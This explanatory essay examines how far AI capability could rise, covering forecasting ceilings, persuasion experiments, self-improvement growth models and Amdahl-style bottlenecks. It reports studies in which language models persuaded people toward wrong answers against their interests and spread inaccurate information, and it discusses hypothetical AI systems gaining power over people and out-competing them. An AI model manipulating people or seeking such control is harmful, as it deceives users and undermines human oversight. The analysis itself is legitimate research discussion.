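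Machines and people could score equally because both have reached the same ceiling, or because machines are passing people on the way to much better forecasts. We cannot tell which from the 31-point gap between the best forecasters and a perfect score, because nobody knows how much of that gap comes from randomness.

We have reason to expect a low ceiling on how accurately anyone can forecast some questions. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict. They use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a sport in which the tallest athlete always won. Financial markets become hard to predict without anyone intending it, because traders who find a pattern bet on it until it disappears. Elections may work this way too, if losing parties change their policies and candidates until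 they can win again.

Other evidence suggests that machines are still improving. The bot team cut a 20-point deficit to about one point in less than a year. Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning they used, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. These were not the strongest bots in the tournament, so the result does not prove that the leaders have room to improve.

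The best evidence that forecasters could do better is that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, as *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports (Alexander, 2026). In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. One surprise proves little, but random errors should fall in both directions, so a better forecaster could avoid errors that keep falling in the same direction.

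AI systems may have more room to improve on questions about what would happen if somebody acted differently. About a year before Alexander wrote, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers are now studying such forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which no one can do with a real election.

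AI therefore seems more likely to be overtaking professional forecasters than to have reached its limit, although its final lead may be small on many questions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and so far the professionals have a tiny lead. A clear answer will need many more questions, since the margin of error in the spring tournament was about 3.6 points either way and reducing it to one point would take roughly 1,300.

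It also depends on what "meaningfully" means. If bots led by five points, they would give a probability of about 74% where the professionals gave 70%. That difference would hardly matter to someone planning for a single election, but it could be worth a great deal to an investor making thousands of bets.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. AI Impacts describes their evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman infer that people with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at running a company. AI Impacts doubts this, because chief executives may be selected partly for charisma and because even a small advantage from intelligence is still an advantage.

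### Persuasion

AI Impacts suspects that persuasion has a fairly low ceiling. One way to manipulate people would be to simulate their brains, test thousands of messages and send the most effective one. This would fail if their brains are chaotic. But a persuader does not need to predict anyone's exact thoughts. Advertisers make money from messages that change the behaviour of only a few percent of people.

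In experiments, AI has already persuaded people more effectively than some humans do. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took an online quiz while chatting with either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude succeeded more often in both cases, even though the human persuaders could earn a bonus. When Claude argued for wrong answers, it led quiz takers to act against their own interests, because they earned less money.

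This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim but does not refute it. The human persuaders were not trained professionals, and the quiz takers had only small sums at stake. People may be far harder to persuade when they could lose their savings.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) provides better evidence on where improvements in persuasion come from. The study tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring messages to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models gave people more information, and more of it was inaccurate. These results fit AI Impacts' doubts about modelling individual minds, but they show that persuasion can improve a good deal without such modelling.

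### Controlling what cannot be predicted

Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They do not try to predict a long series of bounces. A reader in the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way, with a sensible player avoiding situations that would require genius.

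A machine could control the ball even among the disks if it could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and give it a small push. It would only have to predict one bounce ahead, over which the error grows to half a millimetre. Chaos would even help, since a tiny push has a large effect a few bounces later. Similarly, AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, if they adjust the seeding every day as new errors appear.

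The same is true of people. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you force them to be there. A government that can cancel an election does not need to forecast the result. So even if no AI system could forecast well, that would offer limited protection against one that had gained this kind of power.

But a system has to gain such power before it can use it, and other people may resist. If two players can push the ball, each can undo the other's pushes. The system also has to keep pushing. Once it stops, a measurement of the ball's position accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets it predict the ball's path for only about three bounces.

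## Where self-improvement would stop

Physics and chaos limit what any machine can do, but AI systems that design their own successors could stop improving long before they reach those limits. How far they get depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Most recent models of this process use an equation from growth economics.

### When progress speeds itself up

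Let A be an AI system's ability on some scale. The model assumes that ability grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the overall pace and r determines how much a more able system speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and the equation makes A infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

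Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to 40 doublings, assuming the first takes a year. Forty doublings is about 12 orders of magnitude, which is Forethought's estimate of how much software could improve.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 2.5 million years |
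| 0.9 | 7% longer | 209 years |
| 1 | The same | 40 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 14 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2 years |

Near r = 1, a small error in r can change a forecast from centuries to little more than a decade. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to distinguish between such cases. The table also shows that diminishing returns slow growth without imposing a ceiling. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth under the equation never stops.

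The usual way to estimate r comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described two drags on research. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, and a second number, β, measures how quickly. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. But suppose AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. Doubling A then also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and the exponent becomes

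r = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and the 40 doublings take a little under eight years.

### Why improvement comes in rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. In each round, people or machines design a system, train it, test it and put it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of the gains.

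Suppose a system's ability, A, starts at 1 and each six-month round of self-improvement adds A² to it. Ability rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. If ability instead grew continuously under the same rule, it would become infinite after six months, when the system that improves in rounds has only doubled its ability. When improvement happens in rounds, ability can become very large, but it remains finite after any finite number of them.

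A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds have to shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length has no limit. But if the rounds last a year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into two years. In that case even shrinking gains are enough, as long as their total has no limit.

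In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described how self-improvement could accelerate. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. If AIs took over the work behind this progress, each doubling would make them work twice as fast and halve the time to the next doubling, so speeds would become infinite after four years. In practice, new chips need new factories, and faster thinking shortens only part of the time it takes to build a factory.

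Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work, in seconds, but these redesigns would probably soon stop producing gains if the model stayed the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and that checking each new system may take more resources.

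None of this means self-improvement would be slow. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year without heading for a singularity. Ord also points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### From a perfect reasoner to an early stall

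Something would presumably stop the growth in the end. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, starting with the most remote:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, could not predict chaotic systems, and could lose a game that was unbalanced from the start.
- The resources available limit how intelligent a system can be. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
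- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data leaves out a great deal, including things people know but cannot put into words. A very intelligent system might have no way to learn certain skills.
- The first self-improving system may have flaws that stall progress before any of the other limits apply.

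Progress could also stall because the system becomes too large and complicated to improve further.

Ord expects growth to go through distinct phases. At first people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once machines do all the work and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, ability levels off as the system nears a ceiling.

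Suppose each round of self-improvement raises ability by 30%. Two rounds a year give annual growth of 69%. If automation cut each round to a month, ability would rise about 23-fold a year, and growth would then hold at that rate. An observer might think the explosion was over because progress had stopped accelerating, even though most of the gains were still to come. The phases would look different if later rounds brought smaller gains.

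### Two curves that start out alike

Ord models levelling off by subtracting a damping term from the growth equation. The term is tiny at first but eventually cancels all growth. One equation of this kind, with A starting at 1, is

dA/dt = A² − A⁴/K

Growth stops when the two terms are equal, which happens when A reaches √K. Ability levels off at 100 if K is 10⁴, and at 10,000 if K is 10⁸.

When the two systems reach an ability of 10, the first is growing at a rate of 99 and the second at 99.9999, a difference of about 1%. If one unit of time in the equation is ten years, both reach that point after about nine years, only about three days apart. Just over a year later, the first has slowed almost to a stop a little below 100, while the second is close to 10,000.

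Telling the two apart at A = 10 would require measuring the growth of intelligence to within 1%, but researchers do not agree on a scale for intelligence. At A = 30 the difference is still only 9%.

How much warning people get depends on the form of the damping. In ordinary logistic growth, which is exponential at first, a system heading for a plateau of 100 would already be growing 10% more slowly at A = 10 than it would without a ceiling. If the damping set in more suddenly, people would get no warning. Forecasters therefore cannot infer the ceiling from early data unless they already know the shape of the curve from another source, such as physics or a theory of learning.

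Ord reaches a similar conclusion about whether an explosion is happening at all. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the entire relationship between ability and its rate of growth, so returns could be weak over one stretch and strong later. Rising returns are some evidence for an explosion and falling returns are some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

### Would every explosion end at the same level?

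Ord thinks self-improvement might stop well below the limits of intelligence. Some discussions instead assume that it would reach those limits, and treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If Ord is right, two intelligence explosions that began with different methods, data or resources could end at different levels.

The main reason to expect self-improvement to stop at the same level in every project is that a capable system could get past the lower limits on its own. If it reached the limit of silicon chips, it could invent another kind of chip, and if neural networks held it back, it could look for a better method. The laws of physics are the same for every project, so all of them would eventually reach the same limits.

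This argument works only if the system levels off high enough to make the necessary invention. Ruth's machines are slightly better than the best experts, so they might fail to find a better method, just as human researchers had. It is also hard for intelligence to make up for missing data. A developer with no hospital records cannot deduce what is in another developer's millions of complete records, though it could pay for its own trials.

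Progress can also be uneven within one system. Ord notes that even with unlimited effective compute, a system trained on tasks with checkable answers might still do worse than people on tasks without such answers. An explosion in efficiency could then reach its limit without producing superintelligence.

The stopping point of self-improvement matters most for competition between projects. If every intelligence explosion ends at the same level, a project that starts six months late will catch up, unless the leader uses those six months to stop it. If explosions end at different levels, the leader might stay ahead permanently, or a slower project with a better method might overtake it. The stopping point also affects safety research, because a system that stopped far below perfect rationality could make mistakes that a perfect reasoner would not.

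### How large a software explosion could be

Forethought has tried to quantify an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts when AI can do all AI research, and assumes that the chip supply barely grows. Its model has three main inputs: how much faster research goes once AI does all of it, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range.

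They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Progress here is measured at the recent pace, which includes gains from growing computing power. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three years of progress is three orders of magnitude, or roughly the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ten years would be ten orders of magnitude, most of the 12 that Forethought thinks better software could provide.

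The estimates depend heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson conceded that the true uncertainty about this distance is far larger than the range in the model, and that a wider range would make "really dramatic intelligence explosions" more likely. If the wider range also included shorter distances, small explosions should become more likely too, because an explosion that begins close to the limit soon reaches it. A distant limit makes little difference if improvements become hard to find too quickly for growth to keep accelerating.

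### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim that growth would keep accelerating is extraordinary, and that its supporters have not produced the evidence it needs. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised similar doubts in a 2016 paper, summarised in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), pointing to diminishing returns and possible limits to intelligence. Walsh added that believers treat the human level as a critical threshold. There is some reason to do so, because people currently do AI research, and AI can replace them only when it can do the research as well as they can.

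Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns includes the history of computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress stayed steady only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

But chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the same period, so the research needed for a doubling rose by only about 15% each time. If every doubling of chip performance had also doubled the number of AI researchers, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress would have accelerated. An explosion fizzles out only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the supply of researchers. The pattern in chips may not hold for AI software, for which there are far fewer years of data.

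Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly but the remaining tenth still took as long as before, the project would go only ten times as fast. For AI research, that tenth might be experiments that need scarce chips. This is a serious objection to a singularity, and it resembles Ord's argument about generation times. But a bottleneck limits how fast AI improves without limiting how capable it can become, and a tenfold speed-up would still leave society very little time to adjust.

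Thorstad also argues that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. For instance, computing power has grown exponentially, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly. Ord's point about scales weakens this argument, but it equally weakens predictions that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2010 by assuming that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad thinks Chalmers gives this assumption too little support, and he is right that nobody has established it. Good was therefore wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine better than any human designer. But Thorstad's objections do not show that r is below 1, and even if it is, AI could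 still become much more intelligent over several decades.

### What the companies report

AI already does part of the work of building its successors, so researchers can look for signs of acceleration, but they disagree about how to interpret them. Some observers think full automation of AI research is on the way, while others regard today's tools as an ordinary extension of earlier ones, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

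Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

By contrast, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

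The two statements could both be true. If harder problems would have cut the pace of progress by a third, but AI made researchers 50% more productive, the pace would stay the same and much of the progress would still be due to AI. Work may also have sped up between the report and the interview. The report is better evidence on acceleration because it addresses that question directly, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking more generally about what had helped.

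Anthropic seems to have sped up more. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns so far.

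Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica adds that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

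A doubled pace could be the start of the phase in which Ord expects growth to become faster than exponential, or it could be a one-off gain from better tools. Either way, it would be little help in predicting where progress would level off, because distinguishing a plateau of 100 from one of 10,000 could require measuring growth to within 1%, and METR's highest estimate is more than two and a half times its lowest.

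## What extra intelligence, speed and numbers achieve

Ruth and Karim could agree on where AI will stop improving and still disagree about how much that limit matters. Its importance depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a given rise in intelligence achieves. Suppose a health service uses AI to plan treatment, and the first doubling of effective compute saves 100 more lives a year. If each later doubling saves half as many as the one before, four doublings save about 188 lives a year and forty save just under 200. Forethought estimates that software could improve by roughly forty doublings, so in this case Karim's high ceiling would save only about 12 more lives a year than a ceiling of four doublings. If every doubling saved another 100 lives a year, forty would save 4,000 a year.

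### What a genius still has to wait for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists say that an input has low marginal returns when something else is in short supply. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wanted to know what would be in short supply once intelligence was plentiful. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and listed what would hold them back:

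- The outside world moves at its own pace. Cells don't grow faster because a biologist thinks faster, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Laws, habits and governments get in the way. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.
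- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

He also included systems too chaotic to predict, such as Heninger's pinball table.

Amodei finds it implausible that such machines would transform the world within days, and equally implausible that they would add very little. Some of the limits on what they could achieve hold only in the short run. Machines that had to wait for animal experiments might invent cell tests to replace those experiments, and AI could help physicists who are short of data build a bigger accelerator sooner.

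### Speeding up part of a project

A simple formula covers the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described. If a share s of a project takes as long as ever and the rest goes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

The parts of a project that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A ten-year project might involve one year of waiting for experiments and nine years of thinking. If AI thinks 1,000 times faster than people, the nine years shrink to just over three days. The year of waiting remains, so the project goes about 9.9 times faster.

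| Share of the project that takes as long as ever | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | If thinking is 1,000 times faster | If thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would finish it only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times faster.

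But this treats s as fixed, and better reasoning can redesign the project. Suppose the ten years consist of five years of thinking and five of experiments done one after another. Faster thinking alone cuts the total to about five years. If the AI also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only a fifth of them, the project takes about one year. Speed can also help it choose experiments. A system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person has the equivalent of 19 years to think while it waits a week for a result, so it can learn more from each experiment and plan the next one better.

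Drug trials can also take less time when the drug being tested works better. Amodei points out that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and researchers need a very large trial to detect such a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked three times as well would need about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. The disease was also spreading fast, which let the trials record enough infections within a few months.

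Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make biology progress at least ten times faster, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of discoveries into 5 to 10. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, on small budgets, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. This is reasonable but incomplete evidence that ingenuity has been scarcer than equipment. Scientists who make one major discovery also get better laboratories and more talented students, which makes a second more likely, and CRISPR's usefulness is much easier to see now than it was in 1990.

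He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent, even though both rates are at least a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments can impose a fixed delay. If every discovery takes four years of experiments, no amount of intelligence will produce one in the first year, but a thousand projects running side by side could all finish in the fourth.

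### How many of the tasks machines take over

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) extends Amdahl's law to a laboratory that can move a fixed budget between tasks as machines improve. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than people. Suppose everything in that third became infinitely productive while people still did the rest. If bottlenecks were as strong as in Amdahl's law, this would remove a third of the delay and make research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the money it saved on the human tasks, which would speed them up by a factor of 1.5 and make research 2.25 times as fast in total.

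The result changes enormously if the machines also take over work that people do now:

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Machines that are brilliant at a quarter of the work humans do achieve far less than machines that are good at nearly all of it. In Jones's model, a system has to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible. Machines could easily pass that point in pure mathematics and software, but might not in particle physics and drug development.

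The figures are upper bounds, and they assume that microscopes, buildings and accelerators become infinitely productive along with the computers. If AI improved only half of the non-human inputs and took over no human tasks, the speed-up would be 1.44 instead of 2.25. Even a 1.44-fold increase in productivity growth, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, would raise living standards after 150 years to about 47 times today's level instead of 15 times.

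A 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of research fields and found that the median was close to Amdahl's law. But the study compared teams of people with different abilities, so applying its result to machines far more capable than anyone is a large extrapolation. Jones also observes that a computer does in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not progressed dramatically faster. The comparison is fair for a tool that does one job, but a general system could move on to the next bottleneck, which in Jones's model means taking over a larger share of the tasks.

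### Speed and copies without better thinking

Perhaps no machine could ever think much better than Ruth's. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith discusses Chollet's conjecture that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder. Once the ball is almost a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference. Chollet thinks that people have not quite reached this point, and that they can get many of a machine's other advantages, such as a perfect memory, from notebooks and computers.

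Smith accepts that Chollet may be right about intelligence but still expects AI to raise productivity a great deal, partly because people can manufacture more of it. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, while anyone with enough money can build another data centre. He compares this to discovering a way to make more land in the middle of any city.

Another idea is that machines could absorb knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says not even the people at Zeiss know how they do it, because each employee knows a different set of small tricks. An AI system that watched the whole factory through sensors could learn the tricks and test new ones quickly. Smith also suspects that some natural and social processes follow patterns too complicated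 for people to understand but simple enough for machines to use, as human language seems to. Both ideas are speculative, though language models are a good precedent for the second.

Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, whether or not the quality of thought improves. A digital mind can read several books in seconds and hold far more in its working memory than a person can. Its owners can move it to a better computer, pause and restart it, or copy everything it has learned. A new surgeon takes more than a decade to train, but a hospital with one excellent diagnostic system could run a thousand copies of it the same day, and each copy could share what it learned with all the others. Copying also prevents delays. Steve Newman, a software engineer, points out in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* that a team of AIs never has to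 wait for the one member who understands some part of the work, because it can clone that member.

Copying becomes more important as it gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and $950 in ten. An ordinary household could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford now, such as finding hundreds of security flaws in an operating system. If software stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper, by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same work would cost about $17 million after ten years, so the forecast depends mainly on software.

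In "Cognitive Industrialization", AI's present abilities become a commodity that customers can buy from any of several interchangeable suppliers. Costs might fall more slowly where people compete. In computer security, for instance, cheaper AI helps both attackers and defenders, so each side may buy more of it and insist on the newest systems. Tasks that still needed people would become the new bottlenecks.

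Numbers also have diminishing returns. Newman doubts that a million Einsteins could all have an Einstein's effect on one project, since many of them would be doing routine work or waiting for results. Charles Jones's λ, which measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work, gives a rough idea of the loss. If λ is 0.5, a million researchers make only 1,000 times as much progress as one, and if λ is 0.3, only about 63 times. Copies of the same system may have an unusually low λ because they tend to share ideas and blind spots. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, argues that enthusiasts for large teams of AI agents tend to forget that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent.

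The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows that large teams of agents can work. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Even if the agents worked no faster than people, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. But the agents could check their results by computer, so a team could produce many bad ideas and lose only the money spent on running it. A company that let 10,000 agents set its prices could not check their decisions this way.

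### When a small advantage is enough

Nobody is trying to stop a biologist from finding a cure, so success depends on how good the work is. In contests such as wars and elections, it depends on being better than the other side. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about contests between AI and people. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that groups with fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning have often come to dominate others. They give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered.

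Small advantages can decide contests that go on long enough. A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent wins about 64% of decisive games. But over 100 such games, the stronger player would win a majority more than 99% of the time.

The conquistadors' victory over the Aztecs is weak evidence of how much better planning achieves by itself, because smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population and tens of thousands of local allies fought on the Spanish side. An AI system might find human allies too. A large disadvantage in resources may also outweigh greater skill. Newman thinks the best chess program could not beat the human champion if it started without its queen. An AI system that controlled no factories, money or weapons would start with a much bigger handicap.

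Yudkowsky and Soares expect the advantages to be much larger than in any human contest. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about 100 times. Even if it took 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do 27 years of thinking in a day. They say the hardware makes this speed physically possible, but they don't predict that AI will run that fast. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates that today's systems work about ten times as fast as a person. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, adds that once people automate a task, computers usually end up doing it far better and on a far larger scale.

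Newman argued in the days of GPT-4 that the margin by which computers outperform people varies widely from task to task. It is enormous for multiplication and much smaller for chess, and he suspected that it might be smaller still for open-ended work. He therefore thought it worth planning for "intermediate superintelligence", a period when AI is modestly better than people at almost all economically important tasks. He expected this period to last for years, if not decades. It would give people practice at managing machines cleverer than themselves before the machines became impossible to understand, but people would need to know how to manage them safely by the time it began.

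Modest superiority could still have large effects, because gains in skill multiply across levels of planning. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. A twofold loss at each of ten levels would make it take about a thousand times as long. Newman could not tell whether a superintelligent system would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The answer depends on whether human researchers often miss breakthroughs they could have found in their existing data, or whether progress mostly comes from steady, small experiments.

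AI crossed the human range in mathematics quickly, which suggests that Newman's intermediate period could be short in some fields. It could still be long in others, so machines far better at mathematics than any mathematician might work alongside machines only slightly better at management than a good manager.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement will suddenly make machines godlike. He is "increasingly skeptical" that this is the right discussion. His earlier essay gives good reason for this doubt, because cheap, fast and plentiful AI could transform an economy without any explosion. It could also be dangerous without one, for example if a government used millions of copies to watch its citizens. An explosion would still matter a great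 deal, because it would leave people far less time to respond and could turn the modest advantage Newman describes into the overwhelming one Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Measuring the returns

A good test would be to give similar teams the same project, budget and equipment but AI systems of different ability, and compare the results. Benjamin Jones suggests a more detailed version: break a project into tasks, compare AI with people on each, then vary the work put into particular tasks to see how this affects the whole project. A 2025 benchmark called PaperBench already does the first step, dividing the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded individually. Nobody has yet done the whole exercise for a field such as medicine.

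Most of the evidence is about people. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) collects it in support of the theory that the returns to intelligence level off because work also needs physical inputs. A classroom needs a teacher as well as good teaching materials, and a delivery company needs trucks as well as a good route. In the simplest version of such a model, physical and mental inputs are equally important and bottlenecks are as strong as in Amdahl's law, so unlimited intelligence would only double what the same trucks and classrooms produce. This limit would not apply if software could replace the trucks.

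In one study, cognitive ability rose with earnings over most of the range but fell slightly among the top 3% of earners. Lewis Terman's long study followed children with IQs above 140. Most of them did reasonably well in life, but Terman had tested and rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their scores were too low. Both findings suggest that a high score achieves little without luck, drive or opportunity. They are much weaker evidence about machines, because even the cleverest people in these studies had ordinary human brains and worked at human speed.

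Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, yet Kording and Marinescu report that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. They also cite a survey from late 2024 in which AI saved its users 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Current systems are far more capable, so the survey is probably out of date.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models. METR objected to the small sample and to how the questions were framed, and its earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

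Revenue at least shows what customers will pay for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, or a little under fivefold a year. Todd thinks prices are more likely to understate AI's value than to overstate it, because open-source competitors keep them down. But the revenue growth reflects cheaper systems and first-time customers as well as more intelligent systems.

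Software offers the best evidence so far on what happens when machines take over most of the skilled work in an occupation. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because they will keep the work that is hard to specify, such as deciding what to build. Amdahl's law also implies a limited speedup, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If writing code took 40% of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

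Mathematicians have seen a much larger change than programmers, and the difference fits Jones's model. A proof is finished once a computer has checked it, so machines can do nearly all the work without waiting for people. Programming involves more waiting, because a program has to suit its users and they may take months to discover that it doesn't.

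## How the range of levels sets the spread of futures

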